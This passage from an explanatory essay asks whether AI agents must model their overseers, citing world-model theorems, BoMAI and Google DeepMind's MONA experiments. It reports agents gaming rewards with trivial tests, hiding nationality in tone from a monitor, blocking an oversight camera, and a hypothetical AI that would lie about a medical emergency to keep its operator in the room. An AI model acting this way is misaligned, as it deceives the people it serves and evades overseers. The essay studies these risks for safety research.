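| One known job | SAH³/ε² |
| M known jobs | SAH³ log M/ε², until log M reaches S |
| Any weighting of d objectives | d × SAH³/ε², until d reaches S |
| Any job at all | S²AH³/ε² |

Extra jobs require little additional experience at first, because the agent can reuse what it learns about the environment on one job for all the others. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is about 7, so a thousand known jobs take roughly seven times as much experience as one. In an environment with a thousand states, preparing for any possible job would take a thousand times as much. With weighted objectives, the experience required rises faster, in proportion to d, because they cover an unlimited number of jobs. A list that approximates every possible weighting grows exponentially with d, so the logarithm of its length grows in proportion to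 d.

The large gap between learning one job and preparing for every job depends on treating each state as separate. In *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL*, Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues (2022) studied environments in which the transition probabilities depend linearly on d known features of the state and action, so that similar states behave similarly. Ignoring the dependence on H, the experience required in the worst case grows with d² whether the agent has one known job or must be ready for all of them. Neural networks also generalise between similar states, though not in this simple way, so a narrow job may not reduce the experience they need by a factor of S.

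### Planning well with a poor model

An agent can also plan well with a model that is mostly inaccurate. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal* (Agarwal, Kakade and Yang, 2019) analyses an agent that can try any action in any state as often as it likes and record the next state. The agent estimates each transition probability by counting, then plans as if the estimates were correct. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, it needs about 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples for each state and action to come within ε of the best possible value, again leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

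With γ = 0.9, no policy can have a value above 10. To come within 1 of the best policy's value, the agent needs about 1,000 samples for each state and action. Suppose there are a million states and some action leads to each with equal probability. A thousand samples can include at most a thousand of them, so the agent will estimate a probability of zero for at least 999,000 states that are just as likely as the rest. This list of probabilities is almost entirely wrong, but Agarwal and colleagues proved that the agent can still plan well with it. Planning for one reward relies on averages over the next states, and a thousand samples estimate an average well, just as a poll of a thousand voters can predict an election without recording how most people will vote.

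Unfortunately, how often the inspector comes is also an average. Suppose the agent's records include whether the inspector is present, and an absent inspector arrives at the next step with probability 0.2. With a thousand samples, the agent's estimate of this probability will usually be within about 0.025 of the truth, even if its only job is to keep the machine running. An agent can therefore be wrong about nearly every individual transition and still have a good idea of how often its overseers check.

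## Does each added task force the agent to know more?

A robot can do one task perfectly even if its world model is wrong about almost everything else. Each added task may depend on a fact that the earlier ones did not, so a long enough list of tasks might require the robot to know everything. Several theorems show that an added task forces new knowledge only if success at it depends on something the earlier tasks did not test.

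### The good regulator theorem

The oldest of these results comes from a 1970 paper by the cyberneticians Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby, which argued for the claim in its title, "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that responds to a system to keep some outcome steady, as a thermostat does with room temperature. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, worked through the proof and concluded that the title is badly misleading.

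Conant and Ashby judged a regulator by the entropy of the outcome, which measures how unpredictable it is. If a regulator sometimes brings a room to 19 degrees in cold weather and sometimes to 21, it could make the temperature more predictable by always choosing whichever is more common overall. The best regulator therefore always produces the same outcome in a given state of the system. If two actions both lead to that outcome, switching between them only adds noise, so the regulator can stick to one. Its action then depends only on the state of the system, which is all that "model" means in the proof.

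Richens and colleagues object that, by that definition, a policy that takes the same action in every state counts as a model. A night guard who locks the door whatever the weather would then be a model of the weather. The proof also assumes that the regulator sees the true state of the system, so the regulator never has to infer it. Wentworth showed how to drop this assumption, but the result is still weak. The best regulator behaves as if it first estimated the state and then acted on the estimate, but it may not actually contain one.

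Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, add that the original theorem covers only good regulators without unnecessary complexity. Researchers in artificial life have built many agents that do their tasks with no apparent model. Virgo and colleagues proved that an observer can always interpret the internal states of any good regulator as beliefs that change with what it senses. But these beliefs may be trivial, and they depend partly on the observer's choices. Neither version of the theorem implies that an agent with a single task must know much.

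### One memory for many games

Wentworth's main repair adds more tasks and a limited memory. The regulator receives its information in two parts. After the first part, it must decide what to store, with a penalty for storing more. The second part determines which "game" it plays, meaning which choices it has and how each is scored.

Suppose the workshop robot looks around each morning, writes itself a note and forgets everything else. In the afternoon it draws a card offering a bet on what was true that morning. If the only card is an even-money bet that the machine was working, the note only needs to record whether the chance of that was above or below one half. If there are nine cards, with break-even chances of 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%, the note must place the chance within one of ten bands. If there is a card for every possible set of odds, the note must contain the exact probability.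 As long as no card mentions the inspector, the shortest note that is enough for every bet leaves the inspector out. Adding one even-money card about the inspector means the note must record one more yes-or-no fact.

Wentworth proved the general version. Suppose that whenever two observations support different probabilities, at least one game requires the robot to play differently. Then the smallest memory that allows the best possible play in every game must contain exactly the probabilities that the evidence supports, in some encoding. The robot has to store whatever any of the games might use, and it drops everything else because its memory must be as small as possible.

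The half of the result that depends on limited storage is the one that helps an overseer stay out of the robot's model, but it is also the less robust half. A robot with spare memory can record the inspector's visits even though no card will ever require knowing about them.

### Reading a probability from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues proved a stronger result that requires neither a limited memory nor perfect play. Their Theorem 1 assumes that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the transition probabilities never change. The agent sees the full state and does not randomise. For every goal up to some depth n greater than one, its failure rate is at most δ. The agent's policy then determines an estimate of every transition probability P, with

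error ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

A flawless agent has a δ of zero. If it can achieve every goal up to depth 101 and P is 0.8, the error is at most about 0.06. At depth one the bound gives no information, which is consistent with the separate result that an agent competent only at immediate goals need not know the probabilities.

The proof is a recipe for extracting the probability. Suppose the workshop's machine has worn out, so that a repair now succeeds with probability 0.37. Someone gives the robot a goal that it can meet in either of two ways:

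- start by waiting, then succeed in at most k of the next nine repairs
- start by repairing, then succeed in more than k of the next nine repairs

The robot's opening action only commits it to one of the two options and doesn't count as one of the nine attempts. When k is 0, a competent robot opens with a repair, because at least one success in nine is very likely. When k is 9, it opens by waiting, because "at most nine" is certain. It switches somewhere in between, and a flawless robot switches at the median number of successes, which here is three. Dividing three by nine gives an estimate of about 0.33 for the probability of success. Each attempt involves two sub-goals, repairing a broken machine and getting a particular result, so nine attempts and the opening action make a goal of depth 19.

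Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, get a sharper estimate by changing the options. Their agent chooses between exactly r successes and exactly r + 1. With nine attempts at 0.37 each, the chances are:

| r | Chance of exactly r successes | Chance of exactly r + 1 | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | 8.3% | r + 1 |
| 1 | 8.3% | 19.4% | r + 1 |
| 2 | 19.4% | 26.6% | r + 1 |
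| 3 | 26.6% | 23.4% | r |

The robot's preference switches at r = 3. Exactly r successes are at least as likely as r + 1 only if P is at most (r + 1)/(n + 1), where n is now the number of attempts. So the choice at r = 2 shows that P is at least 0.3, and the choice at r = 3 shows that it is at most 0.4. The estimate is the midpoint, 3.5/10 = 0.35. Its error is 0.02 and could not have exceeded 0.05. For goals of the same depth, the bound in Theorem 1 guarantees only an error below about 0.16.

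The robot's opening actions are enough to show that it has information about the chance of a successful repair, even if nobody looks inside it or watches it make a repair. Without that information, it could not reliably choose the better option for every r.

### How long the task list has to be

Theorem 1 assumes competence at every goal up to depth n, but its proof uses very few of them. About n simple goals are enough to determine one transition probability. Nayebi (2026) points out in *What Capable Agents Must Know* that the number needed for the whole model is proportional to n|A||S|². The workshop has 32 transition probabilities, so at nine goals each, the total is 288. A robot that can achieve these 288 simple goals must have a fairly accurate model of the whole workshop, including the inspector's comings and goings.

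The robot could then use that model for other things. Richens and colleagues note that some sets of simple tasks force an agent to learn enough to handle, in principle, any task in the same environment. None of the 288 exercises involves avoiding an inspection, but together they force the robot to learn what it would need to know to plan how to avoid one.

In larger environments the list is long. With a thousand states and ten actions, nine goals per transition make 90 million goals. But they all have the same form, "do this exactly r times in n attempts", and differ only in the details. An agent that can follow any instruction of that form can do every task on the list. Developers who teach an agent to follow instructions in general may therefore add millions of tasks without writing them down.

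The goals can be simpler still. Cifuentes showed that a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures is enough. If the probability of success is 0.37, one success is less likely than two failures in a row (0.63² ≈ 0.40) but more likely than three (0.63³ ≈ 0.25). A flawless robot's two choices therefore place the probability between about 0.32 and 0.38.

Randomising does not let an agent avoid learning its environment either. Cifuentes extended the theorem to agents that choose partly by chance, provided their failure rate is below one half. The proof needs that limit because an agent that tosses a coin over every either-or goal always has at least half the best possible chance of success, and its choices reveal nothing. Nayebi replaced the assumption of competence at every goal with a low average failure rate across the test goals, and showed that this forces a low average error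 across the transitions. Such an agent could still know nothing about a few transitions that involve its overseers.

### Competence in pieces

Lu and colleagues doubt that any real agent meets the assumption of Theorem 1 for long. Suppose an agent's chance of achieving some goal is 90% of the best possible. If a new goal requires it to return to the start and achieve the same thing ten times, its chance falls to at most 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the best possible. They use this argument to prove that an imperfect agent that reacts only to its current state and goal will exceed any fixed failure rate below one once the goals are deep enough. They conclude that researchers should ask what an agent knows about particular transitions rather than about the whole environment.

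Their method uses goals whose best possible chance of success depends on one transition probability and no other, like the repair goals above. If the agent's failure rate on those goals is at most δ, which must be below one half, then for that transition

error ≤ 1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

Here n is the number of attempts. With n = 9 and δ = 0, the formula gives 0.05, as in the worked example. The last term allows for imperfect choices and does not shrink as n grows.

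The bound applies only to transitions tested by the goals the agent has mastered. A robot that handles all the repair goals must know how often repairs succeed, but those goals don't limit how wrong it can be about the inspector. Nayebi says more generally that no theorem of this kind can force an agent to make distinctions its goals never test.

An observer can infer much less about what an agent knows when the agent performs badly. Suppose a robot's goal is to get a broken machine working by the next step, and the robot always waits. With the original machine, repairs succeed 80% of the time and waiting never works, so always waiting is the worst possible policy. But it would be optimal in a false model where repairing and waiting each succeed 40% of the time, and both of those probabilities are wrong by 0.4.

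Lu and colleagues prove that such a false model always exists. Suppose an agent's failure rate on some goals exceeds γ. One can then construct a model in which its failure rate is at most a smaller number δ, and in which at least one transition probability is wrong by more than

(γ − δ)V / ((2 − δ)n)

where V is the best possible chance of achieving the goal and n is the maximum goal depth. An observer who assumes that the agent's behaviour makes sense may therefore recover the wrong model. The robot that always waits might believe the false model, or it might know the true probabilities and plan badly. Lu and colleagues accordingly make no claim about what an agent knows where it fails their test. A developer can't treat a failed test as proof of ignorance.

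The test is also limited in practice because the tester must already have the true value of a transition probability, or a good estimate of it, to certify that an agent knows it. This is a serious restriction for most of the world, but overseers usually know their own timetable and could check whether an agent's choices depend on it.

In their main demonstration, Lu and colleagues built an agent for a maze with 625 positions. They put a key and a door at transitions that had passed the test, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed. The agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route, but when the task was to write on the paper, it wandered and often got stuck in loops. An agent can evidently do some tasks well while its model has large gaps elsewhere. This agent's model had gaps because the agent lacked experience, not because its goals were narrow.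 It planned with a model estimated from a limited number of random steps, and it treated every outcome of an untried move as equally likely. The demonstration therefore does not show that a narrow task would have produced the same gaps in an agent with plenty of data.

### When the environment changes

Tasks can also vary because the world changes while the goal stays the same. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, studied what an agent must know to cope with such changes. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already had some treatment. The doctor can't experiment on the new patients, and so must know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms.

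Richens and Everitt model the environment as a network of variables with arrows from causes to effects. An intervention sets or alters the value of one variable, and the agent learns what has changed. Suppose the agent makes the best decision under every intervention on every variable, and under every random mixture of interventions. Then, apart from rare coincidences in the numbers, its decisions determine the arrows and probabilities for all the variables that influence its reward. If its decisions are slightly worse than the best, they still determine an approximate model, though weak causal links may be missing.

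The method again looks for the point where the agent switches its choice. Suppose the robot earns a point for having its display on when the inspector is in the room, or off when the room is empty, but it can't see whether the inspector is there. Without intervention, the inspector is there two-sevenths of the time, so the display should stay off. Then someone tells the robot that, with probability q, they will keep the inspector in the room. The chance that the inspector is there becomes q + (1 − q) × 2/7, which reaches one half when q is 0.3. A robot that turns its display on at exactly that point has shown that it knows the inspector is normally there two-sevenths of the time.

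An agent needs to know more to cope with changed environments than to pursue new goals in a fixed one. In the workshop example, the lights are on only when the inspector is in. The inspector might turn on the lights, or the lights might bring the inspector. Richens and colleagues point out that transition probabilities generally cannot show which of two things that happen together causes the other. A robot could therefore plan perfectly for every goal in the unchanged workshop without knowing. But if somebody tapes the light switch on, the robot has to know which causes the other to judge whether the inspector is likely to be there.

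Even then, the agent doesn't need to know everything. Nayebi shows that an agent can have every transition probability exactly right and still not know what would have happened on a particular occasion if it had acted differently. For example, it might know how often an inspector accepts quick repairs, but not whether the inspector who accepted today's careful repair would have accepted a quick one.

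The causal theorem covers only decisions that do not affect the environment, such as diagnoses and predictions, so it does not apply to the robot's repairs, though Richens and Everitt expect that it can be extended. It also assumes that the agent copes with a very large set of changes, and an agent that copes with fewer may need to know less.

### Which tasks involve the overseers

The number of tasks matters less than what they test. Adding a thousand machines would force the robot to learn about those machines, but not about the inspector, as long as the inspector affects none of them.

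By contrast, a robot whose task is to be at work on the machine when the inspector next walks in must know something about when that visit is likely. For one either-or goal of this kind, the robot needs to know only a single comparison, such as whether a visit in the next three steps is more likely than not. A series of these goals with different limits would force it to know the timetable more precisely.

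Overseers can also affect a task that never mentions them. For example, the inspector's help might raise a repair's chance of success from 0.80 to 0.81. Only demanding goals would force the robot to learn so small a difference. Lu and colleagues' method estimates the chance of success to within half a percentage point only when the goals involve about a hundred attempts. Much easier goals would be enough to reveal a large influence.

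Asking for help is a more awkward case, because developers usually want AI systems to do it. A robot that can either fix a machine or fetch an engineer must compare its chance of fixing the machine with its chance of finding an engineer. If its repair jobs range from easy to nearly hopeless, choosing well on all of them requires it to know fairly precisely how likely it is to find an engineer. A system that knows when people are available to help may also know when nobody is watching.

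The wording of a goal can reduce how much an agent must know to achieve it. Cifuentes proved that even an agent that can't see the state of its environment must know the transition probabilities if its goals concern that actual state. If its goals concern only what it observes, it may not need to know them. For example, a robot told to make a gauge read green may need to know less than one told to get the machine working. But if the gauge wrongly reads green, the first robot's goal gives it no reason to fix the machine.

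Changes in the environment force an agent to know about its overseers only if the overseers influence its reward. An inspector who only watches the robot has no such influence. But if the robot's reward is the inspector's rating of each repair, the inspector's standards influence the reward on every job, even if no instruction mentions them. To keep earning good ratings as stricter and more lenient inspectors come and go, the robot has to know how those standards affect the ratings.

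## Does a short horizon keep the model coarse?

Overseers often respond to an AI's work only after the AI has finished it, so an agent that cares only about the next step may not need to know how they will respond. Suppose the workshop robot can do a quick repair that immediately earns 0.1 more than a careful one. There is a 5% chance that the inspector will notice and close the workshop for good, and an open workshop earns 0.8 per step on average. The expected future loss is 0.05 × 0.8 × γ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.5 this is 0.04, so the quick repair is better, and the robot can choose correctly without knowing that the inspector exists. With γ = 0.9 the loss is 0.36, so the careful repair is better, but only because of the inspector. The two repairs are equally good at a γ of about 0.71, or a horizon of three to four steps. The drawback of a short horizon is that the threat of closure doesn't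 deter the robot from taking the shortcut.

"Horizon" can refer to the length of the task, how far ahead the training objective counts rewards, or how many steps the agent looks ahead when choosing an action. These can differ. A language model trained to predict one word at a time can write a long report, and a chess program can play an eighty-move game while looking only a few moves ahead.

### Choosing well for one step

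The best evidence that a model can stay ignorant if its task is short is a second theorem by Richens and colleagues. It concerns an agent whose every goal is to be in one of a given set of states immediately after its first action. Even if the agent picks the best action for every such goal from every starting state, its policy doesn't rule out any value from 0 to 1 for any single transition probability.

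To act perfectly, the agent needs only a list of which action is most likely to reach each set of target states from each starting state. The workshop has four states and 16 sets of target states, so the robot's list has 64 entries, each "repair" or "wait". If every next state were as likely after repairing as after waiting, both actions would be equally good for every goal, and any list would be perfect. That would be true whether a broken machine had a 0.01 or a 0.99 chance of working at the next step, so the real robot's list is consistent with both.

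But the list still contains comparisons. If the robot chooses to repair when its goal is a working machine, repairing must be at least as likely to succeed as waiting. This rules out a world where repairing succeeds 20% of the time and waiting succeeds 70% of the time, although it allows either number by itself. A deceptive agent sometimes needs only a comparison. To leave a building unseen, it has to know which of two doors is less likely to have a guard, not how likely a guard is at either.

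A choice between two options also reveals more when an observer already knows the odds of one. If the observer knows that waiting works 30% of the time, a preference for repairing shows that repairs work at least 30% of the time. The bets on the robot's cards in the previous section were also one-step decisions, but the robot had to store an exact probability because there was a card for every possible set of odds. The agent in the theorem doesn't have to, both because its goals are short and because they never give it known odds to compare with.

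A similar result holds for rewards. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) fixed the expected reward for each action in each state and asked which policies could be best as the transition probabilities varied. When the discount factor γ is 0 and there are no ties, only the policy that always takes the highest immediate reward can be best. As γ rises, the transitions matter more. With ten states and two actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies can be best for some γ below 1, provided that the highest immediate reward is not the same in every state.

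But the expected reward may itself depend on a transition. If the owner pays only when the inspector is present, even a robot with γ = 0 has to take the inspector into account.

### Predicting one word at a time

Language models show how much a one-step task can require. In the first stage of training, a model reads part of a text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next.

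This penalty is lowest on average when the model's probabilities are exact, whereas the agent in the theorem needs only a ranking. Suppose that the workshop's log has an entry for every step without the inspector, and that 20% of these entries end with "inspector arrives". A model that gives this ending a probability of 20% has an average penalty of about 0.50. The average is 0.54 if the model assigns 10%, and 0.69 if it assigns 50%.

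Richens and colleagues note that the explicit world models used in reinforcement learning are also usually one-step predictors. If the next state depends only on the current state and action, an agent can chain these predictions to forecast the result of any policy over any number of steps. A model that perfectly predicts the workshop's next state, from a log covering every action in every state, must therefore have all 24 free numbers right, so this one-step task requires enough knowledge for long-term planning.

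Predicting one token well can also require anticipating later ones. After the words "the robot stopped work because of", a model needs some idea of how likely the next noun is to be "inspector" or "engineer" rather than "fault" to give "an" the right probability. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) point out in *MONA* that models trained on next-token prediction can write coherent paragraphs, although nobody trained them to plan one.

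Predicting human text is also an extremely broad task. The text includes audit reports, court transcripts and arguments about how to test AI systems. To get the best possible score on all of it, a model must predict what auditors, judges and AI researchers will write next.

### How errors grow with the horizon

A longer horizon makes an inaccurate model more costly. The standard result is the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published in 2002. It compares the value of the same policy in the real environment and in a model of it. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for rewards between 0 and 1:

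error in value ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

Here ε_R is the largest error in the expected reward for a step, and ε_T is the largest sum of the absolute errors in the probabilities of all the possible next states. An ε_T of 0.1 means the model puts up to 5% of the probability on the wrong states. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out the square in the second term, which makes the effect of transition errors grow with the square of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). The effect of reward errors grows only in proportion to the horizon.

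Lobel and Parr showed that the lemma exaggerates the damage at long horizons, because it keeps adding new errors even after the model's forecast has nothing left to get wrong. They tracked how much the true and predicted distributions over states still overlap. If the model misplaces at most 5% of the probability at each step, at least 95% of the overlap survives each step, which leaves at least 60% after ten steps and 8% after fifty. From this they derived the exact worst case. With ε_T = 0.1 and no error in the rewards, the figures are:

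| γ | Highest possible value | Limit from the original lemma | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 495 | 83 |

An example of the worst case is a machine that never breaks and earns 1 at every step, while the model gives it a 0.05 probability of breaking for good at each step. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the machine is worth 10, but the model's estimate is 6.9. An agent that looks only one step ahead loses nothing from this mistake, as long as it has the immediate reward right.

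When an agent plans with a faulty model, its policy can fall short of the best one by up to twice the worst-case error, but many errors do far less harm. If an inspector affects neither the machine nor the reward, a model that is completely wrong about the inspector leads to the same decisions as an accurate one at any horizon. With a long horizon, a coarse model leads to worse decisions only if it leaves out something that eventually affects the reward, such as an inspector who can close the workshop.

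### Planning less with the same knowledge

Since errors accumulate, an agent with a poor model may do better by looking less far ahead. Jiang and colleagues judged an agent's performance with a discount factor of 0.99 while it planned with a different one. They proved an upper bound on the agent's loss that has two parts. The first comes from neglecting distant rewards, and it disappears as the planning discount factor approaches the one used to judge performance. The second comes from errors in the model, and it grows with the planning discount factor but shrinks as the agent gathers data. The best planning discount factor is usually an intermediate one.

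To test this, they generated 1,000 random environments, each with ten states and two actions. The agent estimated its model from 5, 10, 20 or 50 short sequences of random actions, with 1,000 data sets for each environment and amount of data. On average, the best planning discount factor was well below 0.99, and it rose with the amount of data. They saw the same pattern in a larger problem, where a program planned by randomly sampling possible futures. The best search depth was modest with 5,000 samples, and it increased at 20,000 and again at 100,000.

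A short planning horizon does not by itself make a model coarse. In the experiments with random environments, the agent built its model by counting transitions before it planned, so the model was the same whatever the horizon. An agent that planned with γ = 0 would ignore the transition probabilities but would still have them. Someone who later raised the discount factor, or connected the model to a better planner, could use them immediately. Developers also have a reason to raise the discount factor, because the results show that planning further ahead works better as data accumulates.

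### A sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, combined a short horizon with a preference for simple world models. Their AI, BoMAI ("boxed myopic artificial intelligence"), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator enters replies and rewards. It works in episodes and maximises only the reward for the current one. The operator can open the door at any time, but this ends the episode and gives the AI zero reward for the remaining steps. The AI's rewards are therefore final by the time its words can affect the outside world, so it gains nothing from having power outside the room.

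There is a loophole, because the operator might leave the room and start something that changes the computer's record of the rewards. If the AI's model predicts the stored record rather than what the operator originally entered, the AI has a reason to make this happen. As long as nobody has ever tampered with the computer's memory, a model that predicts the record and one that predicts the original entries both fit everything that has happened so far, so the AI can't tell from experience which is right.

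Cohen and colleagues therefore penalise memory. The AI gives each model an initial probability proportional to β^ℓ, where ℓ is the number of memory cells the model can use during an episode and β is a number between 0 and 1. With β = 0.5, a model that needs ten extra cells starts out about a thousand times less likely. Tracking the outside world during an episode takes extra cells, so the AI should come to favour models in which that world doesn't change until the episode ends.

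This coarseness is deliberate, but it leaves out very little. Between episodes, a model can use unlimited memory to update its representation of the outside world. Cohen and colleagues argue that the design would remain safe "even if it became omniscient", so they are not relying on the AI's ignorance. The operator is also inside the room, so an accurate model of the room has to include the operator. Unlike a behaviorist genie, which would understand the material world but not its overseers, this AI must understand its overseer even while it treats the rest of the world as frozen.

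The safety proof takes for granted that the room is secure and that nobody has tampered with the computer. Cohen and colleagues sketch a suitable room, with a glass box inside two layers of vacuum and concrete and explosives that go off if the vacuum fails. The proof also rests on two assumptions about models:

- The true environment is one of the models the AI considers. To guarantee this, the AI has to consider an enormous range of possible worlds, and Cohen and colleagues call the algorithm "wildly intractable". No practical system could satisfy the assumption in this form.
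- Any sufficiently accurate model that ties the AI's reward to its effects on the outside world needs more memory than the true model. This is plausible but unproven.

Cohen and colleagues' evidence for the second assumption comes from a public leaderboard of game-playing and control programs. For each of ten environments, they took the smallest neural network among the programs that scored above the median. Environments with two to four variables needed between 8 and 24 units in the network's widest layer, and those with 24 variables needed 400 or 1,600. Larger environments seem to need more memory, but the assumption is about every harmful model of a single world, and a trend across different worlds can't rule out a compact harmful model. They present the evidence as preliminary.

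Even if both assumptions hold, the theorem covers only the long run. With a severe enough penalty on memory, the AI will probably settle on harmless models eventually, but there are only informal arguments about the time before that.

The design also gives the AI a reason to study its operator. In the comments on Cohen's forum post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019), Wei Dai objected that the AI would manipulate the operator's mind to get the maximum reward, if it could. Dai also gave the example of an operator who describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. The AI would say no even if the true answer were yes, because an operator who leaves for hospital stops giving rewards. Cohen accepted that the AI's real task is to give answers that sound plausible to the operator. Cohen and colleagues suggest that people could safely correct such deception by trial and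 error, since the AI has no goals outside the room.

### Approval one step at a time

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed a more practical design called MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"). Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action if it leads to high reward later, so an agent can learn a plan that begins with innocent-looking steps and later exploits a flaw in the reward. MONA trains each action only on its immediate reward plus an approval score, which is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The foresight comes from the overseer, and the agent has no incentive to set up an exploit that earns reward at a later step.

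Researchers compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, giving both the same rewards. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Another language model scored the tests for correctness but not for thoroughness. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer. Its measured score was high, but its code did badly on better tests that it had never seen. With MONA, the measured score was lower and the code was better.

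In the second setting, the model processed loan applications. It rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten version alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. The model trained in the ordinary way learned to encode nationality in its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with suspicion, and the monitor did not detect this. The MONA model did about as well as is possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality on an application did not affect its decisions.

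In the third, an agent in a simple grid world earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera was supposed to end the game after the first box, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then score with both. Agents trained to look only one step ahead did the task as intended, while those with a long enough horizon learned to block the camera. With noise added to the approval scores, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task at all, but even with a lot of noise, it performed well at some horizons without blocking the camera.

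The protection depends on how the overseer sets the approval score. In one version of the loan task, the researchers based the score on what happened when a fixed copy of the model made the decision from the rewritten application. The hidden signals came back because the agent could earn approval by influencing the copy. Farquhar and colleagues therefore want approval to reflect whether a plan seems good to the overseer rather than how it turns out. They warn that even a prediction market could bring the hidden signals back if traders spotted them and correctly predicted a high reward.

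Basing the reward on what seems good to the overseer gives the agent a reason to model the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but it does have an incentive to control its current approval. It could mislead a human rater into thinking that an action will lead to good results when it won't. The method also doesn't prevent tricks that fit into one step, such as code that looks up the expected answer to each test.

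The more actions an agent can choose from, the more detailed its model of the overseer must be. To choose between repairing and waiting, the robot only has to know which of the two the inspector prefers in each state. But when a language model's action is a page of text, choosing the best one means ranking a vast number of possible pages by how the reader will judge them, which takes detailed knowledge of the reader's taste. MONA does remove some uses for knowledge of overseers. An agent that gains nothing from later steps has no use for knowing when a later inspection will happen, though it still benefits from knowing how the overseer will see its current step.

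MONA also leaves in place whatever the agent learned beforehand. In one run of the loan experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The model trained in the ordinary way still kept nationality out of its wording and hid it in the tone. The researchers think the model already tended to avoid the subject before training, and that this tendency shaped what it learned.

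## Does imperfect performance leave room for ignorance?

Whether an agent that often fails needs only a rough model of its world depends mostly on where it fails. An agent that falls somewhat short on every long goal must still have an accurate model, but one whose failures all concern the inspector may know nothing about the inspector.

### How much error a failure rate allows

The main theorem of Richens and colleagues limits the error in an agent's transition probabilities for any failure rate δ below one. When the true probability is 0.5, the limits are:

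| Failure rate δ | Goal depth 11 | Goal depth 101 | Goal depth 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.07 |

An agent that achieves only 10% of the best possible chance of success on goals of depth 1,001 must therefore encode the probability about as accurately as one that achieves 90% at depth 101.

Long goals have this effect because acting on a wrong belief makes success much less likely. Suppose a repair succeeds half the time, and the robot must bet on either "at most 15 successes in 50 repairs" or "more than 15". The first bet wins 0.3% of the time and the second 99.7%. Even a robot with a δ of 0.9 can't choose the first, because its chance of winning must be at least a tenth of the better bet's. It can choose the worse bet only when the odds are closer, as with "at most 20 successes", which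 wins 10% of the time. An observer who saw where this robot switched between bets would estimate the repair's probability of success at between 0.4 and 0.6. The error is at most 0.1, less than half of what the theorem allows.

But an agent with a δ of 0.9 at depth 1,001 can still do well at each attempt. A goal of that depth involves 500 attempts. If the agent loses the same fraction of its chance of success at each one, it must keep about 99.5% each time to finish with a tenth of the best possible chance. An agent that loses 1% at each attempt has a δ of about 0.39 after 50 attempts and 0.99 after 500. The theorem's limit for this agent never falls below about 0.08, however long the goals become. Its real knowledge could be much better, since a robot may judge the odds correctly and then fail to carry out the action.

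The table also assumes that the agent never chooses at random, whereas language models usually do. For agents that choose partly by chance, the limit from Cifuentes with m attempts, which make a goal of depth 2m + 1, is

error ≤ √(2P(1 − P)L / m) + 2L / (3m) + 1/m, where L = ln(2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ))

For a probability of 0.5 and 50 attempts, the limit is 0.12 when δ is 0.1, 0.18 when δ is 0.4 and 0.27 when δ is 0.49. When δ is 0.5, tossing a coin is good enough, and the formula gives no limit. An agent that mostly fails is guaranteed to have an accurate model only if its choices are consistent.

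### Rare events

Now suppose the inspector arrives at only 1% of steps. With a goal depth of 101 and a δ of 0.1, the theorem allows an error of about 0.015, which is larger than the 0.01 probability of an inspection. An agent whose model gave inspections zero probability would therefore be within the limit. Richens and colleagues conclude that imperfect agents and agents with short horizons need only sparse models that cover the more common transitions.

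The bets used in the proof do leave this gap. If the chance of an inspection is 0.01 at each step, the chance of none in 50 steps is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, so "no inspections" is the right bet whether the agent believes the probability per step is 0.01 or zero. A flawless agent has to switch at 69 steps, when at least one inspection becomes more likely than none. An agent with a δ of 0.1 can keep betting on "no inspections" up to 74 steps, and one with a δ of 0.9 can do so up to 238.

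However, the theorem assumes competence at every goal up to the stated depth, and other goals can require knowledge of a rare event at a much lower depth. Repairs in the original workshop fail 20% of the time, so three failures in a row have a probability of 0.008. Suppose the robot must choose between "an inspector arrives at the next step" and "the next three repairs all fail". The inspection is more likely, with a probability of 0.01. A robot that thought inspections were impossible would choose the failed repairs, and its chance of success would be only 80% of the best possible, so its δ on this goal would be 0.2. A robot with a δ of at most 0.1 on all such goals must therefore know that inspections happen, even though this goal has a depth of only seven.

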